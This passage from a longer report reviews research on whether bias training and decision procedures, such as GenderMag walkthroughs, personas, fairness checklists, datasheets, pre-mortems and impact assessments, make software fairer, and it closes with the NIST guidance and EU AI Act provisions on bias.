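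A bias score can improve without any change in behaviour because the link between the two is weak; the correlation was 0.09. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, lowering the score by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by only 0.23 × 0.09, or about 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need almost 40,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. Noise in the tests weakens the measured correlation, but even if it hid two-thirds of the effect, behaviour would change by only 0.06 standard deviations.

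Besides associations, the score partly reflects how quickly someone can switch between tasks, and people can fake a better result if given specific enough instructions. Many design faults do not start with an association. The developer of the name form could score as perfectly unbiased and still copy a template with two name boxes.

### An hour of training at a global company

*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment at an international organisation that invited 10,983 salaried employees to an online course in inclusive leadership. The 3,016 who started it worked in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned them to a course on gender bias, a course on bias in general, or a similar-looking course on active listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak. In the bias courses, which took about an hour, participants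 read evidence on stereotypes, took an implicit association test about gender and careers, received their result, and practised ways of overcoming stereotypes in workplace scenarios.

Immediately after a bias course, participants expressed about 0.15 standard deviations more support for women than the comparison group, and they were more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people. The course had just made the desirable answers fairly obvious, so some participants may have given them to please.

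Over the following months, the organisation ran three programmes that had no visible connection with the course:

- It asked employees to name up to five colleagues to mentor informally over coffee. The bias courses produced about one extra woman for every 350 people trained, a difference that chance easily explains.
- It asked for nominations of excellent colleagues, and the courses did not significantly change the number of women nominated.
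- About 14 weeks after enrolment closed, it asked employees to spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new hire, whom it randomly described as a man or a woman. The courses did not significantly change the preference for either.

The bias courses did change how women in the United States acted, leading them to invite about one extra woman to coffee for every five of them trained. Much of this increase came from women seeking out senior colleagues of either sex as informal mentors. The courses seem to have encouraged them to pursue their own careers, which is worthwhile, but did not lead their male colleagues to choose more women.

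Chang and colleagues found that attitudes improved most in groups that had been less supportive of women, while behaviour improved most in groups that were already supportive. This is discouraging for companies hoping to change the people most likely to make unfair decisions. Only 27% of those invited took part, and volunteers may be more open to such training than others.

### What the wider research adds

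*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 randomised experiments from 2007 to 2019. Prejudice fell by 0.36 standard deviations on average, which would be a useful effect, but the effect depended heavily on the size of the study. The table groups the experiments into five by the number of people treated. The last column converts each effect into points on the 0 to 100 scale that survey researchers use to ask Americans how warmly they feel towards Black people.

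| People treated | Average effect (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 0.61 | 13 points |
| 26 to 34 | 0.42 | 9 points |
| 35 to 48 | 0.37 | 8 points |
| 49 to 77 | 0.34 | 7 points |
| 78 or more | 0.19 | 4 points |

The most likely reason is publication bias. A small study can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, and journals are less likely to publish small studies without significant results. When Paluck and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a hypothetical, extremely large study, the expected effect was close to zero.

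Only six of the 418 experiments tested diversity training, and the two largest found an average effect of 0.07. The review also left out prejudice against women, so it provides little evidence about products such as the gym's door system. *A systematic review of diversity, equity, and inclusion and antiracism training studies* found that only 13% of studies used random assignment and that women were the majority of participants in more than 70%. Software teams are mostly male, so they may respond differently.

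The 2025 meta-analysis counted only what employees did at work at least a week after training. Of the 4,853 articles its search found, 11 were usable, and a researcher supplied one more study. The average effect across the 12 studies was 0.29, but nine of them relied entirely on trainees' descriptions of their own behaviour, and those nine averaged 0.40. The two studies that used only other evidence had an average effect of −0.04. One was the experiment by Chang and colleagues. In the other, coworkers rated how trainees treated culturally different colleagues a year after mandatory training, and the results were negative.

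Courses in which participants set goals or planned what they would do afterwards had an average effect of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for other courses. However, all the studies of courses with such planning relied at least partly on self-reports, and the only two studies that used no self-reports were of courses without it. Planning may change what people do, or it may just make them more likely to say that they did what they planned.

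### Seven minutes before a decision

More encouraging evidence comes from a training video that hiring managers received just before they reviewed applications. Arslan, Chang and colleagues, in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (2025), randomly assigned managers at a telecommunications and engineering company with about 100,000 employees to one of three groups. When applications for a vacancy were ready to review, one group received an email with a link to a seven-minute video in which two senior executives asked managers to judge candidates on skills and to consider which backgrounds and perspectives their team lacked. A second group got a similar video about effective teams that didn't mention diversity, and the third got no video.

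The researchers analysed 10,433 vacancies from the second half of 2022, including those of managers who ignored the email. The diversity video raised the chance that a woman was on the shortlist by 3 percentage points, from roughly 25%, but did not significantly increase hires of women. The chance of hiring someone from outside the country where the job was based rose by about 2 points, from roughly 10%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The video about effective teams had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Iris Bohnet, one of the researchers, told Harvard Kennedy School that, as far as the team knew, no earlier field experiment in a company had shown that diversity training affected hiring.

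Arslan and colleagues cannot tell which feature of the video mattered, because it came at the right moment, concerned one specific decision and carried the authority of senior executives. Managers may have become better judges of candidates, or they may have just done what their bosses asked. Even if they were only complying, the result would be useful to a company, because a short message from executives, sent just before a team writes its test plan, might achieve more than an annual course. But managers who were only complying would presumably stop when the executives stopped asking, and a product team would also need to know which users its tests had left out.

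### Training against cognitive biases

Early attempts to train people out of cognitive biases mostly failed, or worked only on problems like those used in the training. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, got better results in two experiments funded by an American intelligence research agency. Participants either watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. The game also led players to commit the errors, gave them feedback on how biased each decision had been, and let them practice.

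The researchers tested participants before the training, immediately after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% at the later test. The video reduced it by about 19% both times. Participants also showed less bias on types of problem that the training had not covered.

One of the six biases was social projection, the assumption that other people think and feel as we do, which is very close to the I-methodology. A designer with less of this bias might have doubted that newcomers to the Digital City would enjoy learning by trial and error as he had. But he would still have had to find out how they did want to learn, and the experiments measured answers to test problems, not whether participants asked other people what they wanted.

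Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game helped 290 business students at HEC Paris when they did not know that anyone was testing them. Players search for a missing neighbour and make eight decisions that tempt them to look only for evidence that fits their theory. The game then teaches them that the best way to test a rule such as "if P, then Q" is to look for a P without a Q.

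For the name form, the rule would be "if a name is real, the form accepts it", so a trained tester would look for a real name that the form rejects. The training is less likely to help with the two name boxes, because a developer who uses a template may never think of it as a rule that needs testing.

The students' real test was a business case, given in an ordinary class and modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Each had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The story made racing seem the better choice. One chart showed engine failures at different temperatures and another showed races without failures, and only students who compared the two could see that the engine would almost certainly fail.

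Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not played it. The abstract reports that trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the shares above give a reduction of 19%. The game prevented about one mistake for every seven or eight students trained, and most trained students still chose wrongly. Students who had played more than six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played within the previous 11 days, although the first group had only 57 people.

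Students chose their own training dates, so the more conscientious ones may have signed up early. To reduce this problem, Sellier and colleagues compared students who trained within three days before the case with those who trained within three days after it, since these groups should be more alike. The gap between these groups was wider, at 48.0% against 72.7%. The result still comes from one school and one case, and randomly assigned dates would have given stronger evidence.

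In an experiment that Martin Shepperd, Carolyn Mair and Magne Jørgensen published in 2018, professional developers made estimates after seeing a misleadingly high or low figure. Some had first attended a workshop on biases in judgement. The figure still influenced their estimates, but less than it influenced those of the other developers. Mohanani and colleagues have called for this kind of test, urging researchers to adapt debiasing methods to software work and evaluate them. The experiment measured estimates, so it bears on fairness only indirectly, for example if a more realistic schedule leaves time to test the software with unusual names.

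### Teaching engineers about fairness

Ethics courses for engineers come closest to the work itself, because students can practise on the kind of data and models they will later use. *How Might Data Science Students Consider Ethics?* (Vincent and Green, 2018) describes a trial in a machine learning class of more than 70 students at Santa Clara University's business school. The teachers offered three datasets in which they expected bias: home mortgages, small business loans, and the COMPAS reoffending scores. About 35 students in eight groups chose one of them. They used free software to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people and reduce the difference.

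Groups working on mortgages and reoffending found that some corrections greatly reduced unequal treatment with little loss of accuracy. One student said she had expected fairness always to reduce accuracy. She also pointed out that the mortgage data lacked credit scores, which banks rely on, so it was weak evidence that lenders had discriminated. A developer who can make both points would be useful when a team is debating a real product.

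The three groups that chose the small-business loans found that the data did not describe the applicants' backgrounds, so they dropped the fairness analysis and did an ordinary project. The lack of this information determined their choice, much as the availability of credit scores had determined the car-loan team's. Students on a short course could hardly have collected more data, and developers at work often face the same limit.

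The trial had no comparison group. Students volunteered for these datasets, and the teachers had told them in advance to expect bias, so the projects show that they could correct a problem someone had pointed out, but not whether they would later notice one that nobody had mentioned. The professor thought the fairness projects were among the better ones in the class, but that may partly reflect which students chose them.

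Cowgill's experiment with about 400 engineers provides stronger evidence on teaching technical remedies. Most of the engineers who received a short guide did not follow it.

### The case for training

Defenders of training can reply that researchers expect too much of a one-hour session. Training most reliably improves knowledge. *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training*, by Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues, combined 260 samples and found an average effect size of 0.38. Training had its largest effects on what participants knew and how much they liked the course, and smaller effects on attitudes and behaviour. Changes in attitude faded, but knowledge lasted and sometimes grew.

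Knowledge about bias could help a team even if it changes nobody's private feelings. Vincent and Green report that their students learned terms for unequal treatment of groups and of individuals, and could calculate both like any other score. An engineer who knows what a proxy is can explain to a manager what is wrong with using health spending to measure illness, and a manager who has taken the same course will at least understand the objection.

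Training may also build support for other measures. In the study by Chang and colleagues, bias courses raised a combined score on survey questions about discrimination and policies to help women. People who accept that they are as biased as everyone else may be more willing to let colleagues check their decisions. Morewedge and colleagues recommend debiasing training to supplement better incentives and clearer presentation of information. Training is also cheap, so even a small improvement could justify an hour of each employee's time.

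The main objection to bias training is that a company may treat it as the solution and do nothing else. After police arrested two Black men who were waiting for a friend in a Philadelphia Starbucks in 2018, the chain announced that it would close all its American stores for an afternoon of bias training. A company can hold such training without changing its rules, targets or bonuses. To find out whether training encourages other reforms or replaces them, researchers could count how often trained and untrained teams later ask for results broken down by user group.

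### The missing experiment

To find out whether training makes software fairer, researchers would have to randomly assign development teams to receive it and then examine the products those teams release. None of the experiments described here does both. Arslan and colleagues randomised training among managers who were making real decisions, but those decisions were about hiring. Cowgill's team measured the fairness of programs, but each engineer worked alone on a set task and nobody released the programs.

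The researchers would need to assign whole teams to bias training, because a trained engineer would pass on the lessons to untrained colleagues on the same project. The other teams should take an equally long course on something else, as in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, so that extra attention does not explain any difference. Testers who do not know which teams were trained would then test every product with users from several groups and count the serious faults.

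The main difficulty in testing whether bias training leads to fairer products is the number of teams required. If 40% of products normally launch with a serious fault for some group and training cuts this to 30%, an experiment would need about 350 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If training cut the share only to 35%, it would need nearly 1,500 in each half. Several companies would probably have to take part. They could do so with little loss by training half their teams, chosen by lottery, before the next release and the rest after it.

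## Checklists, walkthroughs and other decision procedures

Training tries to change the people who make decisions, whereas a decision procedure changes the steps they follow in order to expose biased judgements, whoever makes them. For example, a company could test every sign-up form with twenty real names that other forms have rejected, including O, Šedivý and a few single names. The developer of the name form could then make every error described so far and still find the fault before launch. But she would find only the faults that the list covers, and she would still need time to fix them.

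| Procedure | What goes in | What the team does | What comes out | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenderMag walkthrough | A task, its screens and an invented user | Asks the same questions at every step | Steps where that user would get stuck | Problems unrelated to how people use software |
| Fairness checklist | A project at a given stage | Works through items on harms and affected groups | Answers and open tasks | The team fills it in after deciding |
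| Dataset documentation | A dataset and its history | Answers standard questions about it | A document for later users of the data | The writer doesn't know what is missing |
| Pre-mortem | A nearly finished plan | Imagines that it failed and lists the reasons | Changes to the plan | Nobody thinks of an unfamiliar group |
| Independent scoring | Several options | Scores them privately, then discusses | Scores and reasons for disagreement | Everyone shares the same error |
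| Impact assessment | A planned system | Describes who could come to harm, and how | A risk level and safeguards | The team that wants to launch does the assessing |

### GenderMag

GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a method for finding where software suits some people's ways of solving problems better than others'. It starts by replacing the user a team would otherwise imagine. Sim and Radka (2026) report three studies in which people, including those with design experience, tended to describe users as men.

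*Finding Gender-Inclusiveness Software Issues with GenderMag* (Burnett, Peters and colleagues, 2016) describes five styles that tend to vary with gender. Two personas, Abi (Abby in early versions) and Tim, represent the opposite ends of each range, and a third, Pat, has a mixture. A team can choose a persona's age, job and photograph, but not the five styles.

| | Abi | Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for using technology | To get a task done | Enjoys it for its own sake |
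| Confidence with unfamiliar software | Lower than their peers' | Higher than their peers' |
| Attitude to risk | Avoids features that might waste time | Tries them anyway |
| Handling information | Gathers a full picture first | Follows the first promising lead |
| Learning | Prefers a step-by-step process | Tinkers |

These are differences between averages. In one study that Burnett and colleagues use, about two-thirds of men enjoyed exploring new technology, but so did about a third of women. A change that helps Abi will therefore help many men too.

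The team chooses a task, such as finding and citing a paper, and breaks it into smaller goals and single actions. One member operates the software, another takes notes, and everyone answers three questions as they go:

- Would Abi think of this smaller goal as a step towards what she wants?
- Would she know what to do at this point?
- If she did the right thing, would she know that, and see that she was making progress?

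The answer is yes, no or maybe, with a reason. A "no" or "maybe" marks a possible problem. If the reason involves one of the five styles, the problem counts as an inclusiveness issue, because it should affect people with that style more than others.

The repetition matters because teams easily forget a persona. *Gender-Inclusiveness Personas vs. Stereotyping* (Hill, Haag and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which people mentioned personas in only 2% of their conversation about product decisions. In the GenderMag sessions that Hill and colleagues recorded, people mentioned Abi in 34% of conversational turns, not counting when they were reading a question aloud.

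### One screen, step by step

Microsoft Academic was a search engine for research papers. Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design*, had two researchers who were new to GenderMag walk through it as Abi and then as Tim. In one task, the persona had already searched for papers on cognition and sorted them by citations. To see only papers from the top-ranked institution, the persona then had to find a filter in a panel on the left of the screen.

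The analysts doubted that either persona would manage this easily. They thought Abi would mistake the panel for a chart because it gave the number of papers next to each institution. Tim would probably click a box labelled "Cognition" before looking at the filters. Even if Abi found the right filter, nothing would show that it had changed the results, and someone with little confidence might conclude that she had done something wrong.

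| Problem | Style behind it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The filters look like a chart | Abi avoids unfamiliar features that might waste her time | Removed the paper counts |
| The list is long, so the filter is easy to miss | Tim follows the first promising lead | Listed five institutions instead of ten |
| Nothing confirms that the filter worked | Abi tends to blame herself | Listed the active filters above the results |

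Each change follows from the stated reason. If the analysts had written only "users may not find the filter", the designers might have made the panel bigger, and Abi still would not have known whether the filter had worked.

The same walkthrough would have missed the fault in the name form. None of the five styles concerns a person's name, and the analysts had called their persona Abby Jones, a name almost any form would accept.

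### What teams found in their own software

Burnett and colleagues observed four teams at a state agency and two multinational technology companies as they examined software they built or maintained. Sessions usually lasted about two hours. The teams found problems at 55 of the 99 steps they considered, and cited one of the five styles for 25 of these.

The results depended heavily on the team. Two groups at the state agency examined the same ten-year-old traffic software, whose operators were mostly women. One group, the lead developer and two interns, rarely met the operators and took part because their supervisor told them to. They found problems at 18% of steps. The other group came from the organisation that used the software and had asked to take part. They found problems at 68% of steps. The groups examined different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but a procedure that is meant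 to work whoever follows it evidently still needs people who know or care about the users.

A later field study by Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, followed three teams working on AI products: explanations for a board game, frost warnings for vineyards and an irrigation planner. All three chose Abi. The irrigation team made their Abi a 49-year-old farm manager who used he/him pronouns. The teams recorded 83 problems with what the AI told its users, and their fixes addressed 47. The most common problem, with 27 cases, was that Abi would not understand the AI's output. In another case, the planner described one field as "OK", and the team thought Abi would stop to check the sensor graphs instead of moving on to a field that needed water.

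These numbers are counts of predictions about an invented person. The method also makes large totals fairly easy to produce, since a "maybe" is enough to record a problem. Only a test with real users can show whether they would get stuck.

### Whether the fixes helped

Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested a redesign of Microsoft Academic with 20 academics and graduate students, 11 women and nine men. Half used a paper version of the original and half used a paper version of the redesign. A participant failed a step if they asked for help or made no progress for a minute. There were 13 failures with the original and six with the redesign. Women failed twice as often as men with the original, and the gap disappeared with the redesign.

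The walkthrough seldom raised false alarms, because at least one participant ran into each problem the researchers tested. But it missed some problems, such as the hard-to-notice icon that users had to click to copy a citation. The analysts had worried instead about the window that opened afterwards. Four people failed to copy a citation with each version. According to research that Vorvoreanu and colleagues cite, walkthroughs of this general type miss between 30% and 70% of problems.

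The study is encouraging but small. One change, a clearer marker of how the site had sorted a list of authors, accounted for four of the seven failures that the redesign prevented. Both participants who worked in interaction design happened to get the new version, and they may have coped better with any interface. A company would need a larger test to be confident that the gap between women and men had closed. A study of a second product offers some support. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) compared versions of an AI-powered game from before and after a GenderMag redesign, and Anderson and colleagues report that the later one was more inclusive both by persona and by gender.

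Walkthroughs also take up several people's time. Afroz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag*, built a tool that uses a language model to do them. A software team uploads its screens and chooses GenderMag or a related method, such as a version about social class. In tests on seven products, 90–99% of the problems it reported were correct, and it found 82–89% of those it should have found. An earlier system of AI agents had missed about two-thirds of the problems it should have found.

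The evaluation compared the new tool's results with the problems people found when they applied the same method by hand. If a human team finds half of the real problems and the tool finds 85% of those, the tool finds about 43% of all real problems. Teams that save time with the tool could spend some of it watching users.

### Do personas breed stereotypes?

Abi is unconfident, cautious and, in the original version, a young white woman. Critics of personas object that a team may conclude that women are bad with computers. *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing* describes software built on the assumption that its users, all female secretaries, would always be novices. A persona could make an assumption like that more vivid and make it seem supported by research.

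Hill and colleagues tested one remedy on 86 people, mostly students in the United States, plus 14 software professionals in Germany. Half saw Abi with her usual photograph. The others saw photographs of four different people, including a man, with a note that Abi represented anyone with her styles. Some then used Abi in a GenderMag session, and all rated her character on scales from 1 to 7.

The photographs made no difference to these ratings. Participants rated Abi 4.9 for warmth and 4.4 for competence, whereas earlier research had found 5.6 and 4.2 for women in general and the reverse for men. So they saw her as less of a "typical woman" than the stereotype predicts. They may not have paid much attention to her appearance, since people in the eye-tracking part of the study looked at the pictures for less than 2% of the time.

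Hill and colleagues did find a difference in one measure when they asked participants to name friends who were unlike Abi. Women made up 37% of these friends among people who had seen four photographs and 26% among those who had seen one, which suggests that the extra photographs made it easier to think of women unlike her. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001, but its averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 0.2 if each participant counts once, so chance could explain the difference. People mentioned Abi in 36% of turns with four photographs and 28% with one, so the extra photographs did not reduce engagement.

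This is reassuring about Abi but is weaker evidence about views of women. The experiment had no control group without a persona and did not measure whether anyone's view of women changed. Hill and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people judged personas with Tim's styles to be more competent, although every persona had the same job and skill in mathematics. Participants may therefore look down on Abi's styles, whoever has them.

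Defenders of GenderMag can point out that teams can use the method without believing that all women are alike. Only three of the 20 people in the Microsoft Academic study had all of Abi's styles or all of Tim's, so separate versions for women and men would have suited very few of them. A team can also complete a walkthrough without mentioning gender. Without a written persona, teams usually rely on an unwritten one, which nobody can inspect or correct.

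### Personas and the choice of features

Finding problems in a finished screen is easier than keeping a harmful feature out of the plan. In *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability*, Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) tested whether personas help at the planning stage. They asked 79 computer science students to rank features for a shopping mall's digital screens and facial recognition system. The features were described in 27 user stories, of which nine would benefit society, nine would harm it and nine were neutral. In one, a mall manager wanted the system to recognise people in distress so that staff could help them. In another, a shop owner wanted to track shoppers after they left the shop.

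The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive a set of varied personas, a stakeholder map (a diagram of everyone the system might affect), both, or neither. Students gave each story a priority from 1 ("don't implement") to 4 ("high").

| Group | Students | Average priority, harmful stories | Average priority, beneficial stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 2.46 | 3.28 |
| Stakeholder map | 19 | 2.30 | 3.39 |
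| Personas | 16 | 1.98 | 3.34 |
| Both | 24 | 2.15 | 3.28 |

Personas lowered students' odds of giving a harmful story a higher priority by 58%. For example, if a student without personas had a 50% chance of ranking a harmful story above "low", a student with them would have had about a 30% chance. Personas had no significant effect on the beneficial stories, and the map had no significant effect on either kind of story.

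The students who received personas still gave the harmful features an average of "low priority", so a company with enough time might build them. The rankings of students who received both the personas and the map did not differ significantly from those of students who received neither. Perhaps the map distracted the students who had both, or perhaps the effect of personas is smaller than the first comparison suggests. Each group also worked in its own room with its own supervisors, so a remark or interruption in one room could look like an effect of the materials. Ayoola and colleagues had calculated that they needed 104 students.

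The instructions told students with personas to consider how each feature would affect the people described. A manager could give the same instruction, so this is a fair test of the procedure, but it also hinted at what the researchers hoped to see. The harmful stories were also easy to recognise, because the researchers had revised or dropped stories until six people from different cultures agreed on the type of each one. That selection would have excluded less obvious harms, such as a two-character minimum for surnames.

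The experiment on pairs by Magalhães and colleagues borrowed this design and shares an author with the earlier study, so the two are not independent. In both, the difference was in how readily students marked down harmful features. Students were no more enthusiastic about good features in either experiment.

### Fairness checklists

A fairness checklist is a list of questions and tasks that a team works through at set points in a project. Michael Madaio, Luke Stark, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach developed one with 48 practitioners and published the study in 2020. Its items cover a product from the first idea through definition, prototyping, building and launch to later changes. At the start, a team considers whom the product might harm and whether to build it. Later, the team chooses fairness criteria and tests the product against them.

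The practitioners thought a checklist could turn a few people's private efforts into a normal part of the job. This would help with the silence that Widder and colleagues found among engineers, because someone who fears annoying the manager can say that item 12 is still open, which is less risky than calling the manager's idea unfair. Practitioners also worried that teams would misuse a checklist that did not fit how they already worked. The study shows what practitioners want from a checklist, but it did not test whether teams that use one build fairer products.

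Medicine has better evidence on checklists in general. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals in different countries introduced a 19-item safety checklist. Five years later, David Urbach and colleagues examined 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted surgical checklists, and found that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that chance could explain. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals, and the eight in the first study may have received more support or had more room to improve. Still, the difference in results suggests that a checklist can work well where staff want it but do little where they complete it only because they have to.

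### Documenting a dataset

A datasheet documents a dataset, much as a specification sheet documents an electronic component. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. The dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they collected the data, who is in it, how they obtained and cleaned it, and which uses would be unsuitable.

One sentence about who was missing from the sample would have given the engineers in Cowgill's experiment the information they needed, although many might have ignored it, as they ignored the guide.

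Karen Boyd tested datasheets in a 2021 study. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it to solve a task. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. These engineers opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study had so few participants, and engineers who mention a problem may not fix it.

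A datasheet also depends on what its writer knows and is willing to record. Even an accurate datasheet for the hospital software's cost data would have listed the cost proxy as an unsuitable use only if its writer had already known about the racial gap in spending.

### Imagining failure and scoring alone

In a pre-mortem, a team about to approve a plan imagines that the plan has already failed. Each person writes down possible reasons, the group reads them out, and the team changes the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It gives people with doubts a respectable way to express them, because the manager has asked everyone to explain a failure.

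Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem in 2010 with 178 people who evaluated a plan for handling a flu epidemic. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. This is useful against optimism bias, but lower confidence does not prove that people found the real weaknesses. Articles about pre-mortems often state that imagining that an event is certain makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. That figure goes back to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which measured how many reasons people gave for an event and could not establish whether they were correct.

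A software team that runs a pre-mortem is still prone to availability bias and will probably think of crashes and missed deadlines. A more specific instruction might work better, such as "Six months after launch, a newspaper reports that the form turned away thousands of customers. Who were they?" Nobody seems to have tested this against a general pre-mortem instruction.

Independent scoring reduces the influence of the first or most senior speaker. Many software teams already use it to estimate work, in an exercise called planning poker. Each member chooses a numbered card, and they all reveal their cards at the same time. A team could use the same method to rate the risk that a feature will be unfair.

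In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich estimated facts such as the length of a border, and some of them received information about other people's answers. Those students' estimates became more alike but no more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident. Averaging is useful because independent errors partly cancel out, and seeing other answers made the students' errors less independent.

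Averaging can also hide a warning. Suppose five people rate the risk that a rule will harm some users, and their scores are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 5. The average of 2.2 looks harmless. The person who wrote 5 may be the only one who knows somebody with a single name, so the team should ask for that person's reasons before calculating an average. If all five have only met people with two names, they will all write 1, and rating independently will not reveal the risk.

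### Impact assessments and tools that suggest harms

In an impact assessment, a system's makers write down whom it could harm and what they will do about it. Canada's federal government has required one for many of its automated decision systems since 2020. Officials fill in a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and the score places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels require stricter safeguards, such as outside review and a person who makes the final decision.

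Officials usually assess a system they want to use, so they have a reason to give low scores. They also have to think of a harm before they can score it. An official at a Canadian agency that used the name form might honestly answer that it affected nobody's rights.

Researchers have built tools to help with the second difficulty. One is AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues described in 2023. It combines ways an AI system can go wrong, such as a false accusation, with the people it could affect, and turns each combination into a short story that leaves the harm blank. Crowd workers or a language model then fill in the harm. The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five planned systems, and found that people and the model together produced a greater variety than either alone.

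Farsight, a tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, shows developers news stories about similar systems that went wrong while they write instructions for a language model. It also suggests possible users, bystanders and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study with 42 people who build prototypes of such systems, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it.

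That is a more useful result than a long list, because developers make many choices when no tool is running. But the study measured whether people could identify harms, and a developer under a deadline may identify one and launch anyway. The suggestions come from a language model, so they may overlook the same groups as the code it writes. A team that relies on them might stop looking for other harms once it has dealt with all the suggested ones.

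### Box-ticking

The most common objection to these procedures is that companies can complete them without taking them seriously. Start-ups provide some evidence, because many adopt ethical principles early. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI start-ups in early 2021 for *Ethical AI Development*, a Brookings Institution working paper. Of the 160 firms in their summary, 93 (58%) had written principles for ethical AI. The researchers asked whether the principles had ever led the firm to do something costly.

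| Because of its principles, the firm had... | Firms | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 7% | 11% |

More than half of the firms with principles had done at least one of these things, so the principles were not all for show. The rest may never have faced a conflict, or may have avoided one by choosing their products carefully. But some must have published principles and carried on as before, and the survey doesn't show how many. Only about 6% of the firms contacted took part, and those proud of their conduct were probably more willing to answer.

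Outside pressure seems to matter. Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely than others to have turned down business on principle. The large company may have insisted on certain standards, or careful start-ups may have found it easier to get such a partner.

Written principles may also have little effect on individuals. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The answers of those who were told to consider the code did not differ noticeably from the others' answers. A walkthrough is more demanding than a code of values that most people already claim to hold, because somebody has to look at a particular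 button and write down whether Abi would press it.

A company could check whether its own procedure has any effect by recording how often it leads to a change in a product. If 200 products pass a fairness checklist and none changes, either all 200 were already fair or the checklist is not working. To tell which, someone could plant known faults in some of the products, such as a form that rejects one-letter surnames, and count how many the reviewers report. If reviewers find few of them, the company needs a better procedure. If reviewers find most of them but managers launch the products anyway, the problem is who has the authority to stop a launch.

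### What official texts ask for

NIST, the institute that tested the face recognition algorithms, published a guide to bias in AI, Special Publication 1270, in March 2022. It divides bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and warns against treating the statistical kind as the whole problem. The human biases of individuals include confirmation bias, anchoring and the "streetlight effect", which means looking only where it is easiest to look, as the car-loan team did when it relied on credit scores. Group biases include groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, which is closely related to escalating commitment.

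The guide is voluntary, and it lists biases without giving a procedure for checking for them. A team that reads it will know what the streetlight effect is, but will still have to decide at which meeting to ask about it. NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, gives organisations more structure. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework.

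The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, names one cognitive bias. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This duty concerns people who use the finished system, so it does not cover a developer who accepts a language model's code without reading it, although that is much the same error.

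Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct these biases. This partly solves the problem of teams that cannot compare groups because they have deleted the data. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private organisations to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights, including which groups they could harm, before using them.

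Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a company cannot rely on the original date.

Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, is the only article of the EU's AI Act that mentions diverse development teams. It asks the AI Office and national governments to encourage codes that may cover inclusive design, including "inclusive and diverse development teams" and the participation of people whom a system affects. The codes are supposed to have clear objectives and indicators of whether companies meet them. The Act does not specify the indicators, so the people writing a code could choose to measure the makeup of a team or the errors its product makes for each group of users.
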